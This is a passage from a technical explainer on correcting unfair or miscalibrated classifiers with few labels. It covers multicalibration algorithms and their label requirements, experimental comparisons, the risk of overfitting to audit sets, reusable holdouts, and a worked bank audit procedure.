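| Method | Access to the model | Numbers fitted | Labels for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | Scores | One to three per group | True labels and groups |
| Multiaccuracy Boost | Scores | A small tree or regression per round | True labels |
| FRAPPÉ module | Scores | One weight per feature for a linear module, hundreds or more for a small network | Groups for the penalty, with true labels if it concerns error rates |
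| Deep feature reweighting | Features | About 2,000 for ResNet-50 with two classes | True labels and groups |
| SELF | Features, the last layer and, for one version, an early copy | The same | True labels for the chosen examples, and some groups for choosing settings |
| Fairness-penalized training | The whole training process | Every weight, often millions | True labels for everyone and groups for the penalty |

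Group thresholds also require the group of every new person, which none of the other methods do.

A bank whose vendor returns only scores can use the first three. Penalized training is the hardest to revise, because each new fairness target or value of λ requires retraining the whole network. On Adult, tracing the full trade-off between error and the gap took Ţifrea and colleagues 85 minutes with penalized training and 12 with the module. Some vendors sell the features, usually as "embeddings", and a client who buys them can fit its own last layer without seeing the rest of the network.

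## Calibrating predictions within every subgroup

A bank that only approves or rejects applicants needs to know which side of the threshold each score falls on. If it also uses the scores to set interest rates, their values must be accurate too. Scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of applicants who score 0.8 repay. Multicalibration requires this within every group on a chosen list, such as women and applicants under 30. This is stricter than multiaccuracy, which only requires each group's average score to be close to its repayment rate.

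The usual measure is expected calibration error. For each score v, take the gap between v and the share of people with that score who have a positive label, then average the gaps, weighted by how many people get each score:

ECE = Σᵥ P(score = v) × | v − P(positive label, given score v) |.

*Multicalibration error* is the largest value, over all groups on the list, of the group's ECE times its share of the population.

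### Why this takes more labels than removing average bias

Suppose a bank has 200 labelled applicants from one group, and the classifier gives them only three different scores:

| Score | Applicants | Expected to repay | Repaid | Observed rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 40% | 6.9 points |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 5.0 points |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 60% | 6.9 points |
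| All | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 3.5 points |

The group's average bias is zero, so an audit for multiaccuracy would not detect a problem. But the low scores are 20 points too low and the high scores are 20 points too high, which gives the group an ECE of 0.10. To measure the rate at a score of 0.2 as precisely as the group's overall rate, the bank would need about 770 labels from the group instead of 200. Real classifiers give many scores, and auditors often sort them into ten bands, which leaves about 20 of the 200 applicants in each.

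Small samples also make ECE look worse than it is, because random gaps in either direction count as error. If 200 people are spread evenly over ten bands, even perfectly calibrated scores will have a measured ECE of about 7 points on average.

Recalibrating the scores in the table wouldn't change any decisions at a threshold of 0.5, since 0.2 would become 0.4 and 0.8 would become 0.6. Multicalibration lowers subgroup error only when it moves scores across the threshold. It can also conflict with equalized odds. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5, the false positive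 rate is 100% in the first city and 0% in the second.

### The original algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration together with an algorithm for achieving it. The client chooses a list of groups, a tolerance α and a band width λ, and the algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from an existing model's scores.
2. For each group and each band of scores, find the group's members whose scores fall in the band. Skip the band if it holds less than a share αλ of the group.
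3. Compare these people's average score with their observed rate of positive labels. If the gap is under α/2, move on. If it is over α, get an estimate of the rate. In between, either response is allowed.
4. If there is an estimate, shift all of these people's scores by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat until no scores change, then replace each score with the average score in its band.

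In the table, the first update adds 0.2 to the scores of the 50 applicants who had a score of 0.2. Some of them may also be under 30. If the scores for applicants under 30 were correct before the update, they may now be too high, and the algorithm will have to adjust them when it reaches that group.

The process must end because every update brings the scores closer to people's true probabilities. The update in the example reduces the total squared distance by 50 × 0.2² = 2. In general, an update to a band reduces it by at least α²/16 for each person in the band. If the smallest group is a share γ of the population, this limits the number of updates to

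16 / (α³ × λ × γ).

With α and λ at 0.1 and γ at 0.2, the limit is 800,000 updates. Like the bound for Multiaccuracy Boost, this limit assumes that every update makes the least possible progress.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also analyse a simpler version that removes only each group's average bias. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this version needs 1/(α²γ) labels, while full multicalibration needs 1/(α⁴λ^1.5 γ^1.5). With the same settings, the simpler version needs 500 labels and full multicalibration needs about 3.5 million.

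A group's repayment rate doesn't change when the algorithm updates the scores, so the client can estimate it once and reuse the estimate. Much of the difference arises because the members of a band do change with every update, which creates the same need for fresh labels as in Multiaccuracy Boost. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this need by adding random noise to the answers, which lets the algorithm reuse labels safely.

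There is a proven limit on how much accuracy a model can lose through multicalibration, but this guarantee is weak at practical tolerances. For a tolerance α, the mean squared distance from the true probabilities can rise by up to 6α above that of the original model. At α = 0.05 the allowed increase is 0.30, yet giving everyone a score of 0.5 never produces a distance above 0.25. A related result does show that if the algorithm changes a model's scores a lot, the new scores are closer to the true probabilities.

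### How the number of labels grows

For years, nobody knew the minimum number of labels needed for multicalibration. In 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* settled the question up to logarithmic factors. Reaching a multicalibration error of ε takes about 1/ε³ labels if the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Calibrating scores for the population as a whole takes only about 1/ε², because it is enough to estimate the overall rate and give everyone that score.

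With a fixed list of groups, the number of labels needed also grows as 1/ε², but the multiplier can be very large. The client can divide the population by combination of group memberships and assign everyone the average rate for their combination. Since |G| overlapping groups can produce 2^|G| combinations, this method takes up to about 2^|G|/ε² labels. At ε = 0.05, that is below 1/ε³ only with four or fewer groups, and ten groups could require about 400,000 labels.

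The proof of the lower bound uses a population with about 1/ε kinds of people, such as narrow income brackets. The true repayment rate rises from bracket to bracket, with an unknown shift of about ε up or down in each. The groups are chosen so that combinations of them closely approximate every split of the population at an income threshold.

Suppose a classifier gives the same score to people from many brackets. Because the true rate rises with income, the score is too high for everyone below some income and too low for everyone above it. This pattern shows up as calibration error within the groups, so the errors can't cancel out. A multicalibrated classifier must therefore be accurate in nearly every bracket, which means learning almost all the hidden shifts. Detecting a shift of ε takes about 1/ε² labels per bracket, and there are about 1/ε brackets, so the total is about 1/ε³ labels.

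The matching method makes a single pass through n labelled examples, like the 2026 algorithm for multiaccuracy, and averages the rules it used. It rounds predictions to K scores, which adds an error of about 1/K, and sampling adds about √(K/n). These errors are roughly equal when K is about the cube root of n, which makes the total error about 1/n^(1/3). For a target error of ε = 0.05, this means about 20 scores and 8,000 labels.

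The table compares this with earlier guarantees, converted to the same measure. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including one that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

| Method or limit | Labels | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting for squared error, 2023 | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 trillion |
| A version with smoother tests, 2022 | 1/ε⁸ | 26 billion |
| The original algorithm, 2017 | 1/ε⁷ | 1.3 billion |
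| Online and game-based methods, 2022–2023 | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
| Improved online method, 2025 | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Calibration for the whole population | 1/ε² | 400 |

The two largest numbers come from methods newer than the original. The newer methods' guarantees were designed for other measures and become much weaker when converted.

The 8,000 labels aren't a target for an audit set, because the error is weighted by group share. An error of 0.05 allows an ECE of 23 points in a group that makes up 21.4% of the population, and guarantees nothing for a group of 5%. Bringing the ECE down to 5 points would take about 800,000 labels for the larger group and 64 million for the smaller one, again ignoring constant factors. Like the earlier worst-case bounds, these figures may far exceed what a real population needs.

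The methods that reach 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε³ also choose scores partly at random. No one yet knows whether a method without randomness can match 1/ε³.

*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian et al., August 2026) extended the result to predictions of several linked quantities. A hospital might want to predict a patient's average length of stay, how much it varies, and how often it runs very long. Calibrating k such quantities together takes about 1/ε^(k+2) labels. At ε = 0.05, that is about 160,000 labels for two quantities and 3.2 million for three.

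A model may need to predict the mean and the variance together. If one kind of patient always stays one day and another always stays two, in equal numbers, the variance is zero for each kind but 0.25 for everyone. A model that predicts only the variance can't be calibrated both for each kind and for everyone. This problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no labels, because the probability p determines the variance, p(1 − p).

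### What happened in 40,000 corrections

A client also needs to know whether ordinary training leaves much for multicalibration to fix. Hansen and colleagues applied multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times to over 1,000 models trained on five tabular datasets, which ranged from about 11,000 to 200,000 records. Every dataset in the study, including the image and text datasets described below, had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, each containing at least 0.5% of the data.

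They held back between 5% and 100% of the training data for the correction and trained the model on the rest. They tried many settings for both the original algorithm and a newer family that treats multicalibration as a game between two learning algorithms, then picked the settings that did best on a separate validation set.

Three standard corrections that ignore groups served as comparisons. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Temperature scaling only divides them by a number. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with a step function that follows the observed frequencies but never decreases. All three learn one curve from everyone's labels, so small groups don't limit them in the same way, but they can't fix a problem that affects only one group.

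The smallest dataset, MEPS, is a US survey of medical spending, and the task is to predict whether a household makes at least ten medical visits. The table gives the calibration error of the worst-served group in percentage points, with overall accuracy in parentheses. The error is measured with a version of ECE that smooths over neighbouring scores instead of grouping them into bands.

| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Game-based | Isotonic |
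|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 (86.4%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 7.6 (86.4%) | 8.9 (86.4%) |
| Random forest | 8.3 (86.3%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 10.1 (86.0%) | 8.4 (86.2%) |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 (86.6%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 9.0 (86.6%) | 9.7 (86.3%) |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 (85.7%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 15.5 (82.8%) | 21.8 (84.7%) |
| Decision tree | 16.6 (85.0%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 15.5 (82.8%) | 18.6 (83.8%) |
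| Naive Bayes | 28.7 (71.4%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 15.5 (82.8%) | 12.2 (83.1%) |

The first three models were already fairly well calibrated. The original algorithm made all three worse on both measures. The game-based method's one-point gain for the neural network was within the variation between runs. The other three models started with much larger errors, and both algorithms reduced those errors.

The original algorithm's results are identical for all six models, which is odd because it starts from six different sets of scores. Most likely, the best setting on the validation set held back all of the training data, leaving none to train the model. The algorithm would then have learned its scores from the groups alone. The accuracy of 83.5% fits this explanation, since only about 17% of the households have a positive label and predicting "no" for everyone would be about 83% accurate. If so, the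 large improvements for the last three models came from discarding the model, and the low calibration error mostly reflects scores that hardly distinguish between households.

Much of the 8-point errors could also be sampling noise, because a group that makes up 0.5% of the dataset has only about 55 households, with fewer in the test set. The size of the improvement also depends on how error is measured. For the decision tree, the game-based method reduced the worst group's error from 26.1 points to 15.6 on the measure with ten bands, but only from 16.6 to 15.5 on the smoothed one.

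On the mortgage dataset, HMDA, the algorithms reduced the worst group's error by 3 to 7 points for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, but on the other three datasets they reduced it by at most one point. Hansen and colleagues suspect that HMDA is a harder task, which left the models less well calibrated.

On HMDA, the neural network's calibration error for the worst group was lowest when 40% of the training data was held back for the correction, but its accuracy was about 2 points below its highest level, which it reached with 10% held back. A client that buys a finished model avoids this trade-off, but still has to divide its own labels among fitting the correction, choosing the settings and testing the result.

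### Images, text and reused labels

The correction worked better on images and text. Hansen and colleagues ran another 1,700 corrections on these, holding back 0%, 20% or 40% of the training data. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's calibration error in five of six experiments. The error fell from 7 points to 2 for a network that detects tumours in tissue images, and from 6.0 to 4.3 for one that detects toxic comments. For a network that identifies positive product reviews, it fell from 9.4 to 4.7, but accuracy also fell by about 2 points.

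Isotonic regression improved on the uncorrected model in four of the six experiments. For toxic comments, it reduced the worst group's error to 3.2 points, lower than either multicalibration algorithm did, even though it uses no group information. For product reviews, the worst group's error was still 7.8 points. An overconfident network may be overconfident in much the same way for every group, in which case a single curve can fix most of the problem. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such a method first and checking whether the worst group's error is low enough.

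These gains are weak evidence about small audit sets, because the datasets had 200,000 to 450,000 examples. The study's closest equivalent to a small audit set was 5% of the MEPS training data, at most about 550 households. Even there, the researchers used further labels to choose between many settings. The game-based family needed at least 15 different configurations to get its best results across 30 combinations of tabular dataset and model, so a client can't simply copy one from the study.

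Hansen and colleagues also tested whether the correction could reuse the model's training labels. On HMDA, this worked about as well as holding data back for nearly every model, and it was 2.5 points better for the neural network corrected with the original algorithm. On a dataset of credit card defaults, it raised the worst group's calibration error by 5 to 10 points for many models. A flexible model can fit its training examples so closely that they show almost no calibration errors, which makes them useless for correcting wrong scores for new people.

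### Boosted trees without score bands

Newer methods drop the bands and need less tuning. A 2025 method by Jin, Ding and colleagues trains a single set of boosted trees on the original score, the other features and a yes-or-no feature for each group. Each tree splits the data up to twice in a row, for example by whether a person belongs to a group and then by whether their score is below 0.3. It can therefore find a problem that affects only low scores in one group, and the data determine where to divide the scores. The method's guarantee holds only if more trees of the same kind could barely reduce the squared error.

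Jin and colleagues' method still needs a list of groups, which many clients don't have. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a method developed at Meta that needs only the features that could define groups, such as age and country. In each round, it fits boosted trees h to the features and the current score, and then updates

new log-odds = θ × (old log-odds + h(features, old score)),

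where θ is a number close to 1 that offsets the deliberately small steps of the trees. The new scores may be wrong in places where the old ones were right, so the next round starts from the new scores. The algorithm stops when another round would increase the loss on a validation set, and then refits the chosen number of rounds on all the labels. If the first round doesn't help, the client keeps the original scores.

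Tax and colleagues tested it on 11 datasets, using logistic regression as the original model. Their measure sorts a group's members by score and finds the range of scores where the expected and actual numbers of positive labels differ most. It then divides that difference by the size that chance would typically produce. A calibrated model gets about 1.6 on average in a single group, and the overall result is the highest value in any group. The table gives the average reduction:

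| Method | Groups built from all features | Short list of known groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues' trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| Original algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

MCGrad had a large advantage when nobody had specified the groups, but very little over Jin and colleagues' trees when a short list of groups was available. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the MCGrad team chose its default settings using 35 of Meta's datasets, while the other trees used the software's general defaults.

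The gains were much larger on large datasets. With all features, MCGrad reduced the measure by 93% on an employment dataset of 3.2 million people, by 4% on 30,000 credit card customers, and by 2.8% on the 11,079 records in MEPS. The difference is partly due to the measure itself, which grows with the amount of data if the scores are wrong by a fixed amount. On MEPS the measure was only 3.9 before correction, and even a calibrated model would have a maximum over many groups well above 1.6.

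Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. Their different measures may explain some of the disagreement. Hansen and colleagues measured how large the errors were, whereas Tax and colleagues measured how strong the evidence of error was. In a group of 50,000 people, a gap of one percentage point is about five standard errors, so removing it improves Tax and colleagues' measure a lot but Hansen and colleagues' measure only a little.

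MCGrad has also run on hundreds of models at Meta. In live tests of 27 models, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. On another platform, it reduced average loss for 88.7% of 120 models. These tests measured overall performance rather than performance for the worst-served group, and a safeguard based on average loss can still let a small group's scores get worse. Some models also did worse overall, which Tax and colleagues attribute mostly to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data.

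By default, every final subdivision of a tree must contain at least 160 labelled people. The sum of f(1 − f) over those people, where f is the current score, must also be at least 20, which takes about 420 people if their scores are around 0.05. Without the second rule, a tree could isolate a few people with very low scores and no positive labels, and the method would push their scores to almost zero.

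In an audit set with the same make-up as the 855 face images, a tree could barely separate the 183 or so dark-skinned women from everyone else, and it couldn't then split that group by score. After some labels are set aside for validation, the algorithm might not separate the group at all. A client could lower the minimum group size, but would have only a few hundred labels to check whether the new setting worked.

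## Overfitting to the audit set and how to detect it

MCGrad's minimum group size guards against small groups that look badly served only by chance. Suppose a client checks 100 separate subgroups with 20 labels each, and the classifier's true error is 10% in every one. A typical subgroup will have two errors. The probability that a given subgroup has six or more errors (a measured error of at least 30%) is only 1.1%, but the probability that the client finds at least one such subgroup among the 100 is 68%, even though the classifier serves them all equally well.

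Correcting the classifier's decisions for that subgroup can harm its members. Suppose a fifth of the subgroup's applicants score just below the threshold, and 30% of these borderline applicants would repay. The classifier rejects them all, which is usually right, and is wrong for 5% of the other applicants, so its error for the subgroup is 10%. The audit set has 20 applicants from the subgroup. By chance, three of the four borderline applicants repaid, and the classifier also got three of the other 16 wrong. Approving borderline applicants would reduce the error in the audit set from 30% to 20%, but raise it among new applicants from 10% to 18%.

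Even a correction that did nothing would seem to reduce the subgroup's error, from 30% in the audit set to about 10% among new people. The client therefore has to compare the original and corrected classifiers on the same new people.

Suppose an audit has 20 labels for each of 100 subgroups, and the true error is 30% in one subgroup and 10% in the rest. The 30% subgroup would be hard to pick out, because it would show six or more errors only 58% of the time, while the other 99 would produce 1.1 false alarms on average. With 100 labels per subgroup, the highest observed error among 100 subgroups with a true error of 10% would typically be about 18%, so a subgroup with a true error of 30% would usually stand out.

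### How a correction comes to fit noise

An auditor with many free parameters can find patterns where there are none. For example, if the residuals are pure noise, a linear regression with 50 features, 400 labels and no penalty will still appear to explain about 50/400, or 12.5%, of their variance. Subtracting its predictions from new people's scores adds slightly more squared error than it seemed to remove in the audit set.

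*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports a similar problem when scores were adjusted using 200 to 264 labels. The adjustments worsened calibration for models that had been stable, which the paper attributes to flexible methods such as isotonic regression fitting local noise. Only Platt scaling, which has two parameters, significantly improved confidence scores for the minority. Isotonic regression did well in the multicalibration experiments described earlier, but those had far more data.

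Running too many rounds has a similar effect. Each round of Multiaccuracy Boost fits the error left by earlier rounds, and once the real pattern is gone, only noise remains to be fitted. Kim and colleagues say the client must balance the auditor's flexibility against the number of rounds, and that a flexible enough auditor will eventually overfit. In their experiments, the correction improved results on new people before that happened. Tax and colleagues warn that multicalibration algorithms can also succeed on the examples used for fitting but fail on others.

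Including very small subgroups can distort both the correction and the measurement of its effect. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied group thresholds to models from eight evaluations to equalize the share of positive predictions. For a logistic regression on data about criminal defendants, the largest gap between any two racial groups appeared to grow from 54.5 points to 71.4. But the test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Among groups with at least 30 test records, the gap fell from 38.5 points to 18.7.

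*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) gives an example in which recalibration appears to help or hurt depending on the measure. The paper recalibrated a model with isotonic regression, then looked for the subgroup with the largest calibration error. Without an allowance for noise, the worst subgroup's error rose from 0.41 to 0.53, although even perfect calibration would have produced values of about 0.2 in the selected subgroups. With an allowance for noise, the measure fell from 0.057 to 0.017.

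A client can also overfit by choosing the settings that score best on the audit set. Suppose 30 versions of a correction all have a true error of 20% in some group, and the client compares them on 40 members of that group. If the versions' errors were independent, the best version would typically make three errors, or 7.5%, instead of the expected eight. Real versions share many of their errors, so the best version's measured error is usually closer to its true error. This overfitting matters most for methods that need a lot of tuning, as the multicalibration algorithms did.

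Labels that the model was trained on are especially misleading. In the main experiments, Narla chose thresholds using the same records that trained the models, which a random forest fits almost perfectly. In a health survey of 15,830 people, these thresholds widened the forest's gap between racial groups from 8.9 points to 25.3. When Narla instead set aside a quarter of the training records for choosing thresholds, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 3.7.

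The same change had a larger effect on a dataset of 395 students. Before the change, the gap between the sexes had risen from 23.5 points to 36.3, and with the change it fell to 0.7. The test set probably had only about 80 students, so the 0.7 could easily be off by 20 points. For logistic regression and boosted trees, which fit their training records less closely, setting records aside made the improvements smaller in all four comparisons. A client who buys a model avoids this problem as long as the vendor didn't train on the audit examples.

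### Why reuse breaks ordinary intervals

A vendor may update its model several times a year. If the client refits its correction after each update, checks it on the same test set and keeps the changes that help, the test set gradually becomes part of the audit set. A 95% confidence interval from the test set is valid only if the client chose what to measure without using the test set's labels. After several updates, the correction partly fits noise in the test set, and the interval doesn't account for that.

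*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an extreme case. It uses 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. The simulated analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then combined the 500 features with the strongest training correlations.

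The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on the test set. The standard error was about half a percentage point, so an ordinary confidence interval would have excluded the true accuracy by a wide margin. Each of the 500 features happened to agree with the test labels slightly more often than chance, and combining them inflated the measured accuracy. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and bootstrapping wouldn't have fixed this, because the analyst would still have chosen the features and measured the classifier on the same data.

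Reusing an audit set can do more damage when the questions depend on earlier answers. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) compares the two cases for k questions and n labels. If the client fixes all the questions in advance, the typical largest error grows as √(log k / n), but if each question can depend on earlier answers, it can grow as √(k/n). Ignoring constants, these errors are 7 and 18 percentage points for 20 questions and 600 labels.

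The simplest remedy is to use fresh labels for each question. By a result in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024), the earlier formula for measuring K groups at once then gives the number of labels needed per question, with K now the number of questions. For a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, two questions need about 220 labels each (440 in total) and three need about 240 each (720 in total), so a test set of 600 is enough for two questions but not three.

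Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, treat reuse as a running account. Each update reveals some information about the labels, and the amounts add up. For errors measured between 0 and 1, the average difference between the true and measured values is at most

√( I / (2n) ),

where I is the total information in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. Ten yes-or-no answers contain at most 6.9 nats, which limits the average difference to 7.6 points with 600 labels. Twenty error rates rounded to the nearest percentage point can contain up to 92 nats, which raises the limit to 28 points.

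Choosing among saved versions of a correction or deciding when to stop also counts as using the audit set if it involves another look at the labels. Neither adds to the count if it uses only answers already counted. Zamani and colleagues also point out that ensuring a measured fairness gap holds for new people requires limiting what the model learns about people's other features, as well as preventing it from learning about their groups.

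### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the client and the test set, also known as the holdout. It works as follows:

1. The client asks for an average, such as the corrected classifier's error in a group.
2. The algorithm computes the average on both the fitting labels and the test labels.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the average from the fitting labels. The client learns only that the test set roughly agrees.
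4. Otherwise, it returns the test average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no one person's label has much effect on the answers, a property known as differential privacy. So a correction based on those answers can't depend much on chance variation in individual labels.

In the simulation with 10,000 test examples and a threshold of 4 points, the algorithm prevented the overfitting. The accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points because it treats smaller differences as agreement. When 20 of the features actually predicted the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

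This method is impractical with only a few hundred labels. Suppose a client has 300 fitting labels and 300 test labels, and the true error is 15%. Even without overfitting, sampling variation would make the two measured error rates differ by more than 4 points about one time in six. For a group with 30 labels in each set and a true error of 20%, this would happen about 63% of the time. These false alarms would soon use up the budget. The client could raise the threshold to 20 points, but then the answers could be off by 20 points.

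The theorem behind Thresholdout requires far more data, about 1.1 million test labels to answer 20 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend these constants for direct use. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) explains that such bounds cover an analyst who is trying to overfit, so they're likely to be extremely pessimistic for ordinary work. Adding noise has an advantage when there are many questions, because the data required grows with the square root of their number instead of in direct proportion. But *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* compared such methods on datasets that grew from 500,000 to 1.5 million examples, far more than a small audit would have.

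Another of Dwork and colleagues' arguments implies that an auditor needs fewer test labels if each check returns only "pass" or "fail", because each answer then reveals very little about the test set. Eleven such answers can lead a client to at most 2,047 different questions, and the auditor can apply a Bonferroni correction to all of them. About 570 test labels are enough to keep every answer accurate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With 600 test labels, the client could therefore check 11 successive updates instead of two. This margin applies only to results for the whole test set. For a group with 60 test labels, the guaranteed margin is about 18 points even for a single question fixed in advance.

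### How far true fairness can be from measured fairness

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, study the difference between a model's fairness gap on new people and on the people used for fitting. For the gap in average predictions between two groups of sizes n₀ and n₁, the simplest form of their bound on the average difference is roughly

√( (n/2) × ( 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2) )² × I ),

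where n is the total number of people and I is the information the fitted model contains about them. Suppose a client uses 600 people to choose among ten fixed settings, which can reveal at most 2.3 nats. If the groups have 300 members each, the bound is 17 points. With 540 and 60 members, it is 47 points.

For equalized odds, the bound depends on the smallest cell. With 150 people in each of four cells, the same calculation gives 35 points for the true and false positive gaps added together. If the smallest cell has only 12 people, it gives over 300 points, which is too large to be useful. Halving the smallest cell's share of the data quadruples the number of labels needed to keep the same bound, but only doubles it in Woodworth and colleagues' bound for group thresholds. This newer bound covers many more kinds of models than theirs, but it's a poor guide to sample size when one cell is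 small.

Laakom and colleagues also derive tighter bounds, which they tested on neural networks trained to predict reoffending and income. Every training method they tried overfitted on fairness, most clearly with few examples, and some fairness methods overfitted twice as much as ordinary training. The FRAPPÉ experiment was an extreme case, in which a network closed the gap among about 30 people while the gap on the test set grew.

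The tighter bounds followed the observed differences closely. But each point in the experiments took 1,050 training runs, and calculating the bounds needed extra labelled data, so a client can't get the same estimate from one small audit.

The theory suggests balancing the groups. Laakom and colleagues tried this by filling half of every training batch, the small set of examples used for one update, with people from each group. They collected no extra data. The table gives the gap between men and women in average predictions on new people from the reoffending data, in percentage points:

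| Training method | 250 examples | 250, balanced | 2,500 examples | 2,500, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap itself | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Penalty on dependence between group and prediction | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover, another penalty | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

The reported tenfold improvement holds only for the first two methods, and only with thousands of examples. With 250 examples, balancing reduced the gap by 17% to 42%. Some of the benefit may come from measuring the penalty more accurately in each batch rather than from less overfitting.

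### Penalizing only disparities that noise can't explain

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a more selective penalty called SAFER, which mainly penalizes the part of each group's observed disparity that exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. If a group's true positive rate is 15 points too low and the standard error is 10 points, there is almost no penalty. If the standard error is 4 points, SAFER penalizes about 7 of the 15 points.

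The usual standard error doesn't work well in this calculation because it can shrink towards zero in tiny groups, as in the earlier examples. SAFER instead uses a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better separate rates fit the data than a single shared rate. SAFER also adds a small penalty with no cutoff, because training otherwise stalls near the boundary.

SAFER helped most clearly on a German credit dataset with 500 training examples, where almost no disparity was statistically significant. With a strong fairness penalty, it kept the average cross-entropy loss at about 0.53, the same as with no penalty. A version that penalized every disparity lost almost all its predictive value by trying to remove differences that were probably noise. Its loss reached 0.69, about what a model would get by giving everyone a score of 0.5.

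On the Adult income data, the experiment used 4,522 training examples and 228 overlapping groups, with an average of five positive cases per group. SAFER halved the statistically significant disparity at a loss of 0.383, compared with 0.411 for an ordinary penalty. On three of the other four datasets, SAFER's advantage in loss was at most 0.005. The comparison somewhat favours SAFER because the measure of success is close to the quantity the method is designed to reduce.

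A simulation with gaps built into the data measured the overfitting directly. In groups with about six positive cases and a true gap of 15 points, an ordinary penalty reduced the measured gap by 9.0 points in the training data but only 3.7 points in the test data. At similar overall accuracy, SAFER reduced it by 9.8 points in the training data and 7.1 points in the test data. At matched accuracy, however, the differences between the methods in remaining significant disparities were not statistically significant.

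According to the paper, SAFER may leave real disparities in small groups uncorrected, since a test usually misses even a 15-point gap in a group with only a few positive cases. The small groups in this simulation still improved, probably because group membership wasn't an input to the model, so changes that helped larger groups with the same problem also helped them. A small group with a problem of its own wouldn't benefit this way. A looser significance level protects more such groups but also makes the model react to more noise.

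SAFER changes how a model trains, so a client with black-box access can't use it as published. The client can still apply its principle by making corrections only where the data clearly support them. Narla's results fit this approach. Group thresholds narrowed the gap in 13 of 14 cases where it originally exceeded 20 points, but widened it in three of four cases where it was under 5 points. The first count leaves out groups with fewer than 30 test records in the two datasets where those groups had distorted the results.

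Noise may not be the main reason for that last result. Two of the three cases came from a dataset of 15,845 farm loans, where the new thresholds also raised predicted default rates for every type of business. In one model, these rates rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, which left more room for differences between types.

### A procedure for a few hundred labels

These precautions are inexpensive, but the client has to plan for them before looking at any results:

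1. Write down the groups, the error measure, the correction method and the settings to try. Also write down how large an increase in any group's error would rule out the correction.
2. Set aside a random part of each group as the test set.
3. Use the remaining labels to choose the correction's strength by cross-validation. Among settings that perform about equally well, take the weakest.
4. Choose the number of rounds in the same way, and stop where the error on held-out labels stops falling.
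5. Refit the correction on all the labels outside the test set, then run the original and corrected classifiers on the test set once.
6. Report the change in every group with an interval, including the groups that had no problem at the start.

The last step calls for an interval designed for paired results, because both classifiers label the same people. Suppose the correction fixes b errors and creates c new ones among a group's n test examples. Let b′ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and c′ = (c + 1)/(n + 2). An approximate 95% interval for the change in error is

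c′ − b′ ± 1.96 √( (b′ + c′ − (b′ − c′)²) / (n + 2) ).

The added ones and twos serve the same purpose as the extra terms in the Wilson interval. Most people get the same label from both classifiers, so separate intervals for the two error rates would hide useful information.

### An audit of 600 labels

Imagine a bank that checks what happened to 600 past borrowers, 150 from each of four groups. It decides in advance to use Multiaccuracy Boost with ridge regression, and to try three penalty strengths and up to five rounds. It will reject any correction that might raise a group's error by more than 5 points. The labels divide up as follows:

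| Use | All labels | Per group |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting and choosing settings | 400 | 100 |
| Fitting in each of five cross-validation runs | 320 | 80 |
| Checking in each of those runs | 80 | 20 |
| Final test | 200 | 50 |

Cross-validation checks each of the 400 borrowers once for every setting. The bank compares the settings by their average loss over all 400, because 20 borrowers per group in a single run would be far too few. It then refits the chosen version on all 400 and opens the test set:

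| Group | Original errors | Corrected errors | Fixed | Created | Change in error, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 1 | 1 | −8 to +8 points |
| B | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2 | 1 | −10 to +6 points |
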